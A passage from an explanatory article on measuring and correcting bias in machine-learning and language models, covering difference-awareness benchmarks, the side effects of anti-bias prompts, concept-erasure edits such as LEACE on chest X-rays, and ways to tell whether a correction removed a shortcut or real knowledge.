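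They wrote eight tests of 2,000 questions each. In half of the questions the right answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats them alike. Four tests concern facts, such as law and employment statistics. The other four concern values, such as which of two insults is more harmful. There are two measures:

difference awareness = correct distinctions ÷ questions that call for one

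contextual awareness = correct distinctions ÷ (correct distinctions + distinctions made where none was right)

If a model makes 600 correct distinctions in the first 1,000 questions and 200 unwarranted distinctions in the other 1,000, its difference awareness is 600 ÷ 1,000 = 0.6 and its contextual awareness is 600 ÷ (600 + 200) = 0.75. A model that guesses would score one-third on both measures.

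Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o had near-perfect scores on two older fairness benchmarks but rarely scored above 0.75 on the new tests. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Four kinds of anti-bias instruction, tested on three of the larger models, reduced difference awareness in nearly every case. Some models that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation reversed their answer when told to be fair. The effect was much larger on questions of value than on questions of fact.

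Newer models show the same pattern. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the four tests of values, then used three follow-up prompts to ask them to answer again. Two of the prompts told the model to avoid bias, and the third only repeated the question. Averaged over the three prompts, difference awareness fell in 33 of the 40 combinations of model and test.

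Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models can recognise relevant differences but default to equal treatment because it is simpler. The researchers therefore tried a two-step prompt in which the model first decides whether the groups' situation calls for different treatment and then answers. This raised difference awareness in most cases, but it also had a drawback, which can be seen in GPT-5.6-Luna's answers about whether an occupation needs a special effort to recruit Black or white Americans. The middle column follows from the other two.

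| Prompt | Right when a distinction was called for | Right when it was not | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 77% | 44% | 60% |
| Asked to answer again | 25% | 91% | 58% |
| Two-step prompt | 90% | 14% | 52% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed between the first two rows, although the model went from making too many distinctions to making too few. The two-step prompt pushed it back toward making too many, because in the first step the model decided that 97% of the questions called for different treatment. None of the prompts made it much better at telling which questions called for different treatment and which didn't.

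The correct answers to the recruitment questions are also disputed. The test counts a special effort to recruit Black Americans as correct where they are underrepresented, and plenty of people who know the employment figures would disagree. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such tests depend on the values behind them and advise users to choose tests whose values they accept. The tests of law and fact are better evidence that telling a model to be unbiased can make its answers wrong.

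### Whether developers can manage the side effects

Defenders of bias mitigation can reply that a known bias should still be corrected, and that side effects are a reason to measure more. If a correction halves a serious gap in loan approvals and lowers accuracy by one percentage point, many people would accept the loss. Some side effects can also be predicted. He and colleagues derived a formula that estimates, before any edit, how much a linear classifier's performance will drop because LEACE pushes groups together. On 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of celebrities, the formula explained at least 92% of the variation in the actual loss.

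They also designed a narrower edit that makes the averages equal only among people with the same task label. In the example, it would give every surgeon a profession number of 1 and every nurse −1, regardless of sex. An observer could still guess that a surgeon is probably a man, but only because most of the surgeons are men.

The test used 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the trait to hide was whether the patient had a chest tube, which reveals earlier treatment. A tube isn't a protected attribute, but it is very strongly linked to the diagnosis. Of the images with a tube, 88% showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. The results are reported as AUCs.

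| | No edit | LEACE | Narrower edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis by a linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Diagnosis by a small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Detecting a tube among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

The narrower edit avoided about three-quarters of the linear classifier's loss and hid the tube about as well as the broader edit within each diagnosis, though a nonlinear model could still detect the tube after either edit. The narrower edit's benefit depended on a strong association. On the celebrity photographs, it helped mainly with the most strongly related third of the 85 pairs, and the improvement across all pairs wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

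Another approach undoes part of a model's training. Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, took three language models that had been trained further for a specific task and subtracted their old weights from the new ones. They split the difference into components ordered by size, kept the largest 5% to 20% and discarded the rest. In all 12 combinations of model and task, this reduced the accuracy gap between cases that fit a spurious correlation and cases that don't. The gap shrank by 23% to 68%, while accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points.

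That is promising for such a simple method, but the researchers picked the best cut-off for each combination from the same results they report, so the benefit would probably be smaller on new data. They also can't say how much of the improvement came from removing the shortcut and how much from returning the model towards its earlier state. The largest model had 7 billion parameters, and all the tasks were classification. The edit needs no group labels, but a developer needs them to measure the gap and choose a cut-off.

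The defenders' reply works best when developers know which side effects to look for, but a list of side effects can have gaps, just as a list of protected groups can. A team that corrects gender bias can check for side effects involving race and religion, but nobody may think to check physical appearance.

### Telling removed bias from removed knowledge

When a model becomes less accurate after a correction, it may have lost a shortcut it shouldn't have been using, or it may have lost knowledge it needs. Kumar and colleagues propose comparing it with a clean model, one that never had a reason to use the trait. To build one, a developer trains on people who all have the same value of the trait, for example only women's biographies. The comparison focuses on the cases that go against the correlation, such as female surgeons and male nurses:

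spuriousness score = | 1 − (corrected model's accuracy on these cases ÷ clean model's accuracy on them) |

Suppose the clean model is right for 80% of these people and the biased model for 60%. The biased model's score is 1 − 60 ÷ 80 = 0.25, and a successful correction would bring it close to 0.

The developer should make the same comparison for the typical cases, here male surgeons and female nurses. Suppose the biased model, helped by the stereotype, gets 95% of them right and the clean model gets 85%. If the corrected model's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%, it has lost only the shortcut. If it falls to 70%, the correction has also removed knowledge about the professions. Without the clean model, a developer would see a drop in both cases but couldn't tell how much of it was acceptable.

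A simpler check is to apply the correction to the clean model. That model has no bias to remove, so any drop in accuracy is damage. Iterative null-space projection failed this check on all four of Kumar's tasks.

Nobody can build a clean version of a large language model this way, because its training text is full of references to race and sex. A developer can instead test the correction with paired questions like those of Wang and colleagues, preferably ones with a settled legal or factual answer. If the model gets better at treating people alike where it should and stays as good at recognising real differences, the correction has probably removed only bias. If it gets worse at recognising differences and the correction was an instruction in the prompt, removing the instruction should bring back the right answers, because a prompt can't delete anything from the weights. If the correction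 edited the weights, the knowledge may be gone, and the developer would have to restore the old weights or retrain the model.
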